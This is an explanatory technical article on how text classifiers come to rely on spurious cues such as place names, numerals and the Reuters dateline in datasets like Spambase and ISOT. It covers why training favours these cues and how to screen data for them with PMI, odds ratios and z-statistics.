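# Spurious Lexical Cues in Text Classifiers: Why Models Rely on Place Names and Numbers, and How to Test for It

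## What a spurious lexical cue is and how it gets into the data

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, favourable or unfavourable, true or fake. Its makers collect correctly labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Training can pick up any regularity in the examples, including patterns that come more from how the examples were collected than from what the classifier is meant to detect. A town's name, a telephone code or a news agency's stock phrase may be associated with one label throughout a dataset but not outside it. A classifier that relies on such words can score very well on that dataset but fail on data collected elsewhere.

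Spambase, an early example, is a collection of 4,601 e-mails that four people at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto, California, assembled in the summer of 1999. Of these, 1,813 (39.4%) are spam. The spam came from the postmaster and from individuals who had filed it, while the legitimate mail came from filed work and personal correspondence. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), the file that documents the collection, states that the word "george" and the area code 650 therefore indicate non-spam. One of the four was George Forman, who donated the data and whose listed telephone number began 650-857. On average, "george" makes up 1.27% of the words in a legitimate message and, to two decimal places, 0.00% of the words in a spam message. The feature list on the *Spambase* page of the University of California, Irvine, which hosts the data, also includes "857",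 "hp", "hpl" and "labs".

A text classifier processes text as tokens, which are words, numbers, punctuation marks or, in many newer models, fragments of words. A lexical cue is a word, number or phrase whose presence helps predict the label. A genuine cue is part of what makes the label correct, such as "excellent" in a favourable review. A spurious cue helps predict the label in one dataset, but changing it alone would not change the correct label. For example, "George" might help predict that an email is not spam, but replacing it with "Martha" in a memo about a budget meeting would not make the memo spam.

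A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious cues, works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. "Mail that mentions George is fine" is a shortcut. Hopkins and colleagues point out that such indicators are useful in a personal spam filter, and the rule might have kept working for years in Forman's own inbox. It can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. For example, the rule would not help identify legitimate mail in an office where nobody writes to George. For a general-purpose filter, the documentation suggests either hiding the telltale words from the model or gathering a very wide collection of legitimate mail.

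Conflict cases reveal a shortcut. In these examples, the cue points to one label but the correct label is another, such as a chain letter that opens "Dear George". They are usually rare, so average accuracy hides the model's errors on them, but worst-group accuracy reveals them. To compute it, an evaluator groups the examples by both cue and label, measures accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest figure.

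### The Reuters dateline

ISOT is one of the most widely used datasets for fake-news detection research. It contains 21,417 true articles, all from the Reuters news agency, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Reuters articles typically open with a dateline that gives a city and the agency's name, as in "WASHINGTON (Reuters)". In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found the agency tag in 99.21% of the true articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

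Those two percentages are enough to work out how well a one-word rule would do. Suppose the rule is to call an article true if it contains the tag and fake if it does not. Its accuracy is the share of true articles with the tag, weighted by how common true articles are, plus the share of fake articles without the tag, weighted likewise:

0.9921 × 0.477 + 0.9996 × 0.523 ≈ 0.996

So a rule that ignores what the articles claim is right 99.6% of the time. The result looks different when broken down into the four combinations of cue and label, using counts rounded from Verma's percentages.

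| | Contains the Reuters tag | Lacks the tag |
|---|---|---|
| True articles | about 21,248, rule always right | about 169, rule always wrong |
| Fake articles | about 9, rule always wrong | about 23,472, rule always right |

Worst-group accuracy here is zero. We can also use the same formula to estimate the effect of distribution shift. If only one true article in twenty came from Reuters and nothing else changed, the first term would shrink to 0.05 × 0.477 and the rule's accuracy would fall to about 55%, not much better than chance.

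Each article also has a subject field, which gives away the label even more completely than the tag does. Reuters articles are filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones under six other headings. A classifier that Verma gave only this field made no errors.

### Why a random test split misses the problem

Developers normally test a classifier by shuffling the dataset and splitting it into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they measure its performance. This detects a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a spurious cue, because shuffling spreads the cue over both sets in the same proportions. The probability of label *y* given cue *w*, written P(*y* | *w*), is therefore the same in both, apart from chance variation.

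Take a fifth of ISOT as a test set, close to 9,000 articles. It would contain about 34 true articles without the tag and about two fake ones with it. A model that had learned the tag and nothing else would get those 36 wrong and all the rest right, and its developers would see a near-perfect score. A larger random test set only estimates the same misleading quantity more precisely. Reshuffling does not help either. Verma's best simple model scored 0.9905 on a single test set and 0.9916 under cross-validation, in which each fifth of the development data takes a turn as the part held back. (The figures are F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the model's alarms are right with how many of the real cases it catches.)

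Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, also criticize much of the field for using random splits, which leave the same dataset biases in both training and test data. They trained BERT, a small pre-trained language model, on ISOT. It reached an F1 of 0.999 on held-back ISOT articles, but 0.354 and 0.224 on two other fake-news collections, a drop that the ISOT test score did not reveal. Source cues don't explain the whole drop, because the collections also differ in topic and in what their makers counted as fake.

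### How cues get into a dataset

Spambase and ISOT acquired their cues in the same way. Their collectors took each of the two classes from a different source. Anything characteristic of a source, such as a colleague's first name, a local area code or a dateline, then becomes a sign of the class. Labelling the examples accurately makes little difference. In Spambase, the numeral 650 predicts the label almost by construction, and more care in deciding what counts as spam would not have removed it.

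When people write the examples themselves, their writing habits also introduce spurious cues. The best-studied case is natural language inference, in which a classifier must decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. To build large datasets for this task, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked for three hypotheses, one per label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) includes an example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the hypothesis that follows, a worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock. For the one that may or may not be true, the worker wrote that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. Counting the people and adding a motive are quick ways to write a hypothesis, and workers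 who must write many will tend to reuse them.

As a result, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In the 2018 paper, a simple classifier trained on hypotheses without their premises, which should make the task impossible, did far better than always guessing the most common label. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a hypothesis-only classifier in a similar test by other researchers beat that baseline on six of ten inference datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model given only the hypothesis.

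Negation is harder to classify as a spurious cue than a word like "george", because deleting "not" from a hypothesis often does change the right answer. The spurious part is the rule that negation means contradiction regardless of the premise. A list of strong predictors is therefore not enough to separate spurious words from genuine ones.

Writing habits persist when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports an experiment in which language models wrote hypotheses from the same instructions the crowd workers had received. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses picked the correct label from three options 86 to 96% of the time.

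Spurious cues also enter the data through events, which are the most common source of place-name cues. An event links a place to a label for a few weeks or months, and a dataset collected during that time preserves the link. Spiliopoulou, Medina Maza and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events*, worked on classifiers that pick out tweets urgent enough to show to emergency officers at once. They imagine an earthquake in Seattle when the only labelled tweets come from an earlier one in Los Angeles. Street names, damage and times would all differ. Within a single disaster, though, a place name can be informative. If the town of Monroe were the epicentre, tweets about Monroe really would be more urgent, and a model trained on them would learn the name as an important feature, even though it would be no use in the next earthquake.

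In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) include locations, hashtags such as #JakartaFlood, and numbers such as casualty figures among these event-specific cues. Hashtags get into the data partly because they are the search terms used to retrieve the tweets. One tweet in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data reports that flood deaths in the Philippines had reached 23, and it is labelled "critical". The deaths justify that label, but the exact figure does not, since 22 or 31 deaths would have been just as urgent.

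Collecting the two classes at different times has a similar effect, because the news differs between periods. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, examined dozens of misinformation datasets for words and dates that predict the label too well, and found both problems in ISOT. In TruthSeeker2023, they found that tweets containing "michigan" were consistently labeled "false", presumably because the collectors had gathered false claims about a handful of episodes there. A classifier trained on this data could learn to label tweets false because they mention Michigan.

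Text added after the author finishes writing can also introduce cues. Publishing software adds photo credits, captions and video links, archives add reference numbers, and litigation adds codes to scanned documents. In ISOT, Verma found that "featured image", "getty images" and "video" were among the strongest signs of a fake article, because the fake articles came from websites and still had page elements mixed into their text. Signs of a Reuters article included weekday names and "factbox", a wire-service heading.

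Cleaning a dataset later tends to remove only the cues somebody has noticed. *FakeSwarm* (2023), a paper on a fake-news detector, describes removing source information from ISOT to make the data "as objective and unbiased as possible", because texts that began with Reuters were always true. The same passage treats the subject field as useless for telling true from fake, although Verma's classifier recovered every label from that field.

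### A cue in the data and a cue in the model

Verma also found that the Reuters tag contributes surprisingly little to a trained classifier's score. A simple linear model reached an F1 of 0.9935 with the tag in place, and 0.9886 after Verma removed the agency's name from every article and retrained the model. The name alone is enough to sort 99.6% of the articles correctly, but the model does almost as well without it because so much else about Reuters house style indicates the same label.

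The experiment cannot show that the first model ignored the tag. The first model may have put most of its weight on the tag, and the second may have turned to weekday names and photo credits only once the tag was gone. Or the first may have spread its weight over all of these cues from the start. Either explanation is consistent with the two scores. Reliance is the degree to which a trained model's output changes because a cue is present, and neither word counts nor a retrained model's score measures it.

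Models sometimes rely heavily on a spurious cue. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted a place-name cue in a dataset of short texts with four emotion labels. They began each text with a sentence naming the country or city where the writer had supposedly written it. In the training data, "excitement" always came with a country and "neutral" always with a city, while the two labels in between got a mixture. BERT scored 91.5% on test texts with the same pairing, even though none of their place names had appeared in the training data. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the pairing, which filled the test set with conflict cases, accuracy fell to 33.7%.

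The inference datasets also contain many cues, but the outcome there was different. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a classifier could label correctly from part of the input, edited the rest so that the correct label changed, and tested models trained on complete examples. Those models mostly predicted the new label despite the cues in the unedited part. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks, datasets and ways of using a model, but found that models given the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

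Counting how often a word appears with each label can show that the word predicts the label in a dataset, even before any model exists. Showing that a model depends on the word requires an experiment on the trained model.

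## Why training settles on place names and numbers

Ordinary training does not distinguish spurious cues from genuine ones, because a town's name can bring predictions closer to the labels just as much as a description of a collapsed building can. This is easiest to see in logistic regression, one of the simplest text classifiers, because it has a single weight for each word.

### The push on a single word

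To classify a text, the model adds up the weights of the words in it, plus a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + sum of the weights of the words present))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a text whose label *y* is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for a text whose label is 0. The derivative of this loss with respect to a word's weight is *p* − *y* if the text contains the word, and zero if it does not. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so each round of training changes a word's weight by

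step size × sum of (*y* − *p*) over the texts that contain the word

Suppose that 12 tweets in a disaster dataset mention Monroe and that all 12 are urgent (*y* = 1). An untrained model gives each a probability *p* of 0.5, so the sum of the errors (*y* − *p*) is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The sum falls to 1.2 when the probabilities reach 0.9, and to 0.12 when they reach 0.99. It never reaches zero or turns negative, because every tweet that mentions Monroe is urgent. The weight on Monroe therefore keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, for as long as training lasts.

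The word "trapped" appears in 400 tweets, 360 of them urgent. Its sum is 360 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 0.9. If no other word had any weight, "trapped" would settle at a weight of about 2.2. Given enough training, "Monroe" would exceed that weight based on 12 tweets from one disaster.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevents this. If we still ignore all other words and set the penalty to half the squared weight, "trapped" settles at 2.14, "Monroe" at 1.76 and a word from a single urgent tweet at 0.40. The order is now sensible, but a tweet that would otherwise be 50% likely to be urgent still becomes 85% likely once it mentions Monroe. Stopping the training early has a similar effect, since a weight learned from 12 tweets grows more slowly than one learned from 400.

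Rare words often appear with only one label by chance. In a dataset with two equally common labels, a word that occurs in three unrelated texts has a one in four chance of appearing with the same label each time. A large vocabulary contains thousands of words that rare, including many surnames, village names and exact figures. Mentions of a place also tend to come in clusters from a single event, which makes them even more likely to share a label.

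### How one cue crowds out another

Training adjusts the weight of every word in a text using the same error, *y* − *p*. Once one cue has made that error small, the weights of the others change little. For example, if 100 urgent texts all contain a certain hashtag, 60 of them also contain "trapped", and neither appears in any other text, then at the start, when *p* is 0.5, the errors sum to 50 for the hashtag and 30 for "trapped". By the time the model gives all 100 texts a probability of 0.99, the sum for "trapped" is 0.6, a fiftieth of what it was. The word has gained some weight by then, but it will gain very little more.

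*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described frequent features starving less frequent ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified neural network trained with cross-entropy if the two features differ in strength and some examples contain both.

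In the simplest demonstration, a network was trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points just enough for a straight line to separate the crescents led the network to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, the usual forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

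Pezeshki and colleagues also tested images of handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training examples and only 10% of test examples. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while a model trained on greyscale copies reached 73.0%. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, and colour really was the better predictor in training. More telling is that a penalty on large outputs, which stops the model from becoming so confident, raised test accuracy to 68.4% on the same training data. (They tuned the penalty using the test condition, which a developer normally could not do.)

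Starvation may be one reason Verma's classifier did almost as well without the Reuters tag. Removing the tag would have left more error for the model to learn the other cues from. This explanation fits a dateline better than a rare town name. A cue that appears in nearly every article of one class can starve the other cues, whereas "Monroe", which appears in 12 tweets, is more likely to gain weight where stronger words have left some error uncorrected.

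### When an easier cue beats a better one

So far a cue's advantage has come from how often it occurs and how well it predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it from the input (availability). They built artificial datasets with a "core" feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that agreed 90% of the time or less. They then made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale by up to 64 times relative to the core feature, and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

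When the features were equally predictive, neural networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even when that feature was the worse predictor. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. Hermann and colleagues proved for a simplified case that linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with a common nonlinear unit do.

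The two properties are hard to separate outside such a design. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability, measured in trained models, rose as its correlation with the correct label increased.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a related preference, for features that need only a simple rule. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary. The simplest feature separates two classes with a single cut-off, while in a more complex feature the classes alternate in five or seven bands. To see which features a network used, they shuffled one set of features at a time across examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, but shuffling all the complex ones did not change it, even when there were 249 of them and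 each predicted the label perfectly.

In another test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was always right. The networks still used the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%, so they were able to learn the better rule. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later treated the idea more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

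Linear classifiers can learn shortcuts too. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained plain logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 input columns. One column always gave the correct label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger. The rest were random noise. The model got every training example right but scored below 40% when the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

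Many sets of weights classify all 1,000 examples correctly, but gradient descent moves towards the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights overall. A column ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight, so using the shortcut keeps the weights small. The shortcut fails on about 100 examples, which the model memorises by combining bits of noise. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence with a penalty on squared weights, which also favours small weights. Regularisation can therefore reduce reliance on a rare shortcut, such as the name in the Monroe example, and still leave the model dependent on a common one.

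This probably also explains why linear models did well in Hermann and colleagues' tests. The inputs contained the two features and no noise, so a model had nothing it could use to memorise the exceptions. Real text is closer to Puli and colleagues' setting because it is full of rare words that can serve as noise. A classifier could label every article with a Reuters tag as true and memorise the few exceptions by the rare surnames in them.

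### What this implies for names and numerals

Most of these experiments used artificial vectors or images, so applying them to place names requires some inference. The logistic regression result applies directly, because if a word always appears with one label, training pushes its weight in only one direction. A bag-of-words model, which records only the words a text contains, can detect "Monroe" with a single weight, whereas judging whether somebody needs rescue requires combinations of words, negation and context. By Shah and colleagues' measure, the name should therefore be the simpler feature, but they did not test language.

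Reliance on numerals needs a further explanation, because each exact figure is rare. A bag-of-words model treats "23" and "31" as unrelated, so what it learns about one does not carry over to the other. Modern language models represent each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. If numerals share a component of their embeddings, training on any text that contains a figure affects how the model uses that component.

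Suppose that 200 tweets each contain a different number and that 170 of them are urgent. At the start of training, each number on its own contributes a push of at most 0.5 toward or away from "urgent". The component that all the numbers share receives the sum of these pushes, which is 170 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 70 toward "urgent". The model could then learn to treat any number as a sign of urgency, including numbers it has never seen.

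We have direct evidence of this kind of generalisation for place names. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, BERT applied the planted rule about countries and cities to place names absent from its training data, so it must have learned something about the two categories. Models plausibly generalise across numerals in the same way, but this is an inference. If they do, deleting the particular numerals that a word count flags would not remove a rule about numerals in general.

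### How fine-tuning moves words together

Developers usually build a modern classifier by fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples for a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings as well as the weights on top of them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined this change by listing the words closest to a given word before and after fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

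In one experiment, Amazon reviews were filtered so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words the model represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music", but afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". "Book" moved in the same way towards "perfect" and "remarkable". The fine-tuned model scored 95.7% on test reviews filtered the same way, but only 53.3%, close to chance, on unfiltered reviews containing either word.

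The same thing happened to names that nobody had planted. In a dataset of online comments, "Canada" appeared with the toxic label 94% of the time. Before fine-tuning, its neighbours were places such as Spain, Australia and California, and afterwards they were words such as "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "idiots". In a set of film reviews, "Spielberg" was near similar-looking surnames before fine-tuning and near "exquisite" and "remarkable" afterwards.

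Chew and colleagues measured the movement by using a second classifier, trained on unfiltered data, to score how positive or negative each word's neighbours were. The average change was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" and 0.03 for "film". The model can treat two near-synonyms quite differently, presumably because "film" still appeared in both positive and negative reviews, which pushed it in opposite directions and kept it in place. Names from outside the training data don't have these opposing examples to keep them from moving.

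The lists of neighbours come from feeding the model one word at a time, so they do not show how it represents "Canada" within a sentence. A change in neighbours also does not prove that this change causes the model's errors. However, when Chew and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the final layer, accuracy on reviews with the planted words was 77.3% instead of 53.3%, which suggests that the change plays a causal role. The remaining errors show that a classifier can learn the cue even when the model's representations of words stay the same.

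### Whether a generative classifier avoids the problem

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns the probability of a text given each label, then picks the label under which the text is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that generative training should prevent starvation because the model must keep improving its predictions of every word, whereas a discriminative model can stop learning once a few cues settle the label.

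Their measurements support the first half of that argument. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of groups such as Muslims or women, the discriminative model's gradient on the majority of examples soon faded, while the generative model's did not. Their generative classifiers also had better worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy on all five benchmarks they tried, though only CivilComments consists of text.

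A model can keep learning about genuine words while still using spurious ones. A generative classifier's score for a label is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token. A name that appears under only one label contributes heavily to that sum, just as it receives a large weight in logistic regression.

*Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers used gradient descent to train two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data with a 90% shortcut. The discriminative network had better worst-group accuracy at every amount of data. They also had a language model rewrite film reviews so that positive ones usually sounded like Gen Z slang and negative ones like Shakespeare. With a 90/10 pairing of style and sentiment, worst-group accuracy was about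 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2, an older language model.

Both teams tested models on CivilComments and got nearly opposite results. The figures for Kasa and colleagues are for their largest models trained from scratch.

| What the model learns to predict | Li and colleagues: average / worst group | Kasa and colleagues: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
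| The label only (encoder model) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% / 35.4% | 92.1% / 54.0% |
| The text, given the label (generative) | 79.8% / 61.4% | 90.0% / 36.7% |

Model size cannot explain all of this. Kasa and colleagues criticise earlier work for comparing different architectures, but Li and colleagues ran one comparison in which both models had the same architecture and parameter count. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the discriminative model and 61.4% for the generative one.

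A more likely reason is that the two teams' classifiers traded off errors on toxic and harmless comments differently. Li and colleagues chose their models by accuracy averaged equally over the two labels, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the more common label. A classifier that flags more comments as toxic catches more of the toxic comments in each group, but its average accuracy falls because most comments are harmless. Li and colleagues' generative model fits this pattern, with average accuracy 11 points below the discriminative model's. However, they also report that the generative model has better worst-group results at any given level of average accuracy, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

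The balance between labels also affects the most extreme result on the other side. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an average accuracy of 88.6% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. A model that labeled every comment harmless would get the same scores without relying on any mention of a group.

The artificial tests also differ. Li and colleagues compared linear discriminant analysis, a classical generative method, with logistic regression. Kasa and colleagues object that the classical method has an exact solution suited to this kind of data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of how each model finds its weights. The amount of noise also matters. Li and colleagues used about a thousand noise columns and few examples, which led logistic regression to overfit. Kasa and colleagues used at most 64, and it was the generative network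 that deteriorated as they added more. Li and colleagues themselves found that the generative method's advantage disappeared when the genuine feature became less consistent.

The middle row of the table shows why readers should not read too much into any of these scores. Both teams trained a model to predict the text and then the label, yet their worst-group results differ by almost 19 points, which is more than several of the differences between methods. A developer who chooses a generative classifier therefore still needs to test the specific model they have trained.

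### Fine-tuned models, probes and prompts

Further experiments tested which of two features a classifier follows when both predict the label perfectly. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to distinguish, for example, Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They covered 37 features in 663 pairs and gave each feature a "strength", similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier will follow. For fine-tuned models, the strengths predicted the correct feature 92.4% of the time on pairs left out of the calculation.

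They did the same with probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. For probes, the ratings were right 96.5% of the time, but the two rankings had only a moderate correlation of 0.63. A feature's strength for a probe depended mostly on how far it shifted the activations, averaged over the passage. Fine-tuned models responded to short marks inserted once, such as a random string of characters, more strongly than that shift would suggest. A name or number is also a short mark in a longer text, so fine-tuned models may be more likely than probes to rely on one, though the experiments do not settle this.

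Features present throughout a passage, such as its language, were among the strongest for both methods, and lying was among the weakest. When two features were close in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, so test results for one model may not hold for a retrained replacement. These findings call for some caution because AI agents ran most of the experiments, and the experimenters gave their overall story about an 80% chance of being right and expected at least one conclusion to be wrong.

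A prompted model receives instructions instead of further training on a developer's dataset, but it can still pick up a pairing from labelled examples in the prompt. In 32 of the contests, the experimenters supplied such examples without changing any weights, and the resulting ranking again correlated at about 0.63 with the fine-tuned one. The preferences were roughly six times weaker, and a model this small could barely do the task, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

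Instructions can also affect what a model learns from fine-tuning. When the training prompt named the intended feature, the fine-tuned model usually shifted towards it, and in a 27-billion-parameter model this happened even when the feature was lying. Naming the feature had little effect on probes.

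## Screening the training data for words that predict the label

Developers can look for words that predict the label before they train a model. They count how many texts with each label contain a given word, score the word by how uneven those counts are, and discard words whose imbalance could be due to chance. They then check the remaining words on data they set aside, and repeat the count for whole types of word, such as all place names. Developers still have to judge which of the predictive words are spurious.

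### Four ways to score a word

In an invented example, an emergency service has 10,000 labelled messages, half of them urgent. The town of Harwick appears in 200 of the messages, and 180 of those are urgent. Counting messages is better than counting mentions, because a message that repeats the name ten times is still only one piece of evidence.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word *w* and a label *y* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

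PMI(*w*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*w*, *y*) / (P(*w*) × P(*y*)) ] = log₂ [ P(*y* | *w*) / P(*y*) ]

For Harwick and "urgent" this is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. Zero would mean no association. The highest possible value here is 1 bit, which a word reaches if every message containing it is urgent, even if it appears in only one message.

Local mutual information (LMI) corrects for this by multiplying PMI by P(*w*, *y*), the share of all messages that contain the word and have the label. For Harwick, LMI is 0.018 × 0.85, or about 0.015 bits.

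The odds ratio divides the odds that a text is urgent when it contains the word by the odds when it doesn't. The odds are 180 to 20 with Harwick and 4,820 to 4,980 without it, which gives a ratio of 9.3. The ratio is zero or infinite for a word that never appears with one of the labels, so analysts often add 0.5 to each of the four counts.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic, which measures how surprising the imbalance would be if the word had nothing to do with the label:

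*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of texts with the word, *p̂* is the share of them that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. Harwick's *z* is 0.4 / 0.0354, or 11.3.

The four scores can rank the same words quite differently. The table compares Harwick with a smaller town and with a common word that is only slightly associated with the label "urgent".

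| Word | Messages | Urgent | PMI (bits) | LMI (bits) | Odds ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick | 200 | 180 | 0.85 | 0.015 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| A town seen six times | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.0006 | infinite (13.0 after adding 0.5) | 2.4 |
| "please" | 4,000 | 2,200 | 0.14 | 0.030 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

PMI and the odds ratio rank the small town first, based on six messages. LMI ranks "please" first because it is so common, and *z* ranks Harwick first. PMI also favors rare words in ISOT, the fake-news dataset. The Reuters tag, which appears in more than 21,000 articles, has a PMI of 1.067 bits with the label "true", while a surname that appears in a single true article has 1.068.

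Analysts who use PMI therefore usually adjust it for rare words. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* added 100 to every count before computing PMI. Doing the same with the invented data would lower Harwick's PMI to about 0.49 and the small town's to 0.04. The adjustment works, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary.

A PMI ranking also misses common words that are only slightly associated with a label. In SNLI, a large inference dataset written by crowd workers, Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest *z* for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment (the label for a hypothesis that follows from its premise). They then took a model trained on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. On average, the model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a high *z* for that label than when it had a low *z*.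 The paper acknowledges that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this is only weak evidence about how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

A word can have a high *z* and still contribute little to overall accuracy. A classifier that called every Harwick message urgent and every other message not urgent would get 180 + 4,980 messages right, or 51.6%, compared with 99.6% for the Reuters tag in ISOT. Relying on the word could still do serious damage locally, because the 20 harmless messages from Harwick are all conflict cases. Under that rule, urgent messages from everywhere else are conflict cases too.

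### Allowing for chance and for repeated testing

A screen tests thousands of words at once, so some will look predictive by chance. A word that occurs in six unrelated messages has a 1 in 32 chance of having the same label every time. If 3,200 words each occur six times, about 100 of them will appear with only one label, even if none has any connection with the label.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues applied it to SNLI's vocabulary of 28,000 words with an overall rate of 0.01. Each word has to pass a one-sided test at 0.01 / 28,000, which requires a *z* of about 5. Harwick would pass easily, but the town seen six times would fail.

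If two labels are equally common, a word that always has the same label has a *z* of √*n*, so it needs about 25 occurrences to be flagged. This formula is an approximation that is unreliable for small counts, and an exact binomial test would require 22. Monroe, the town in the earlier example with 12 urgent tweets and no others, would have a *z* of only 3.5 if half the dataset were urgent. It would not be flagged, although training could still give it a large weight. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged words that are false alarms, is less strict and suits a first screen whose results a person will review.

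For the held-out check, the developer splits the data before counting anything, chooses suspicious words from one part and recomputes their scores on the other. If the 100 lucky words each appear in six messages in the second part too, only one or two of them would be perfectly one-sided in the same direction again. Messages containing "Harwick", however, should still be about 90% urgent.

Checking words on a random split removes only those that looked predictive by chance, so Harwick stays on the list whether or not it is spurious. The test also assumes that the messages are independent. If a single flood produced most of the 180 urgent messages, or if many are copies of one another, 11.3 greatly overstates the evidence that Harwick messages are usually urgent. Removing near-duplicates and keeping each event on one side of the split helps.

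Large datasets have the opposite problem, because almost every common word eventually passes the significance threshold. Gardner and colleagues modelled collection bias by supposing that a person discards a fraction *r* of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. A fraction 1 / (2 − *r*) of the word's remaining examples then have the other label. If *r* is 0.1, that fraction is 52.6%, which is hard to detect in 200 examples but would pass the Bonferroni threshold after about 8,900. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect without reducing it, so the size of the association matters as well as its significance.

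### Pooling names and numbers by type

Most place names and exact figures are too rare to pass any sensible threshold. Suppose the invented dataset also contains 60 small towns, each in six messages, with no message naming more than one. No single town can have a *z* above 2.4, but if 270 of the 360 messages are urgent, the pooled category "small town" has a *z* of 9.5. Pooling also reduces the number of tests. With 20 types instead of 28,000 words, the Bonferroni threshold falls from about 5 to 3.3.

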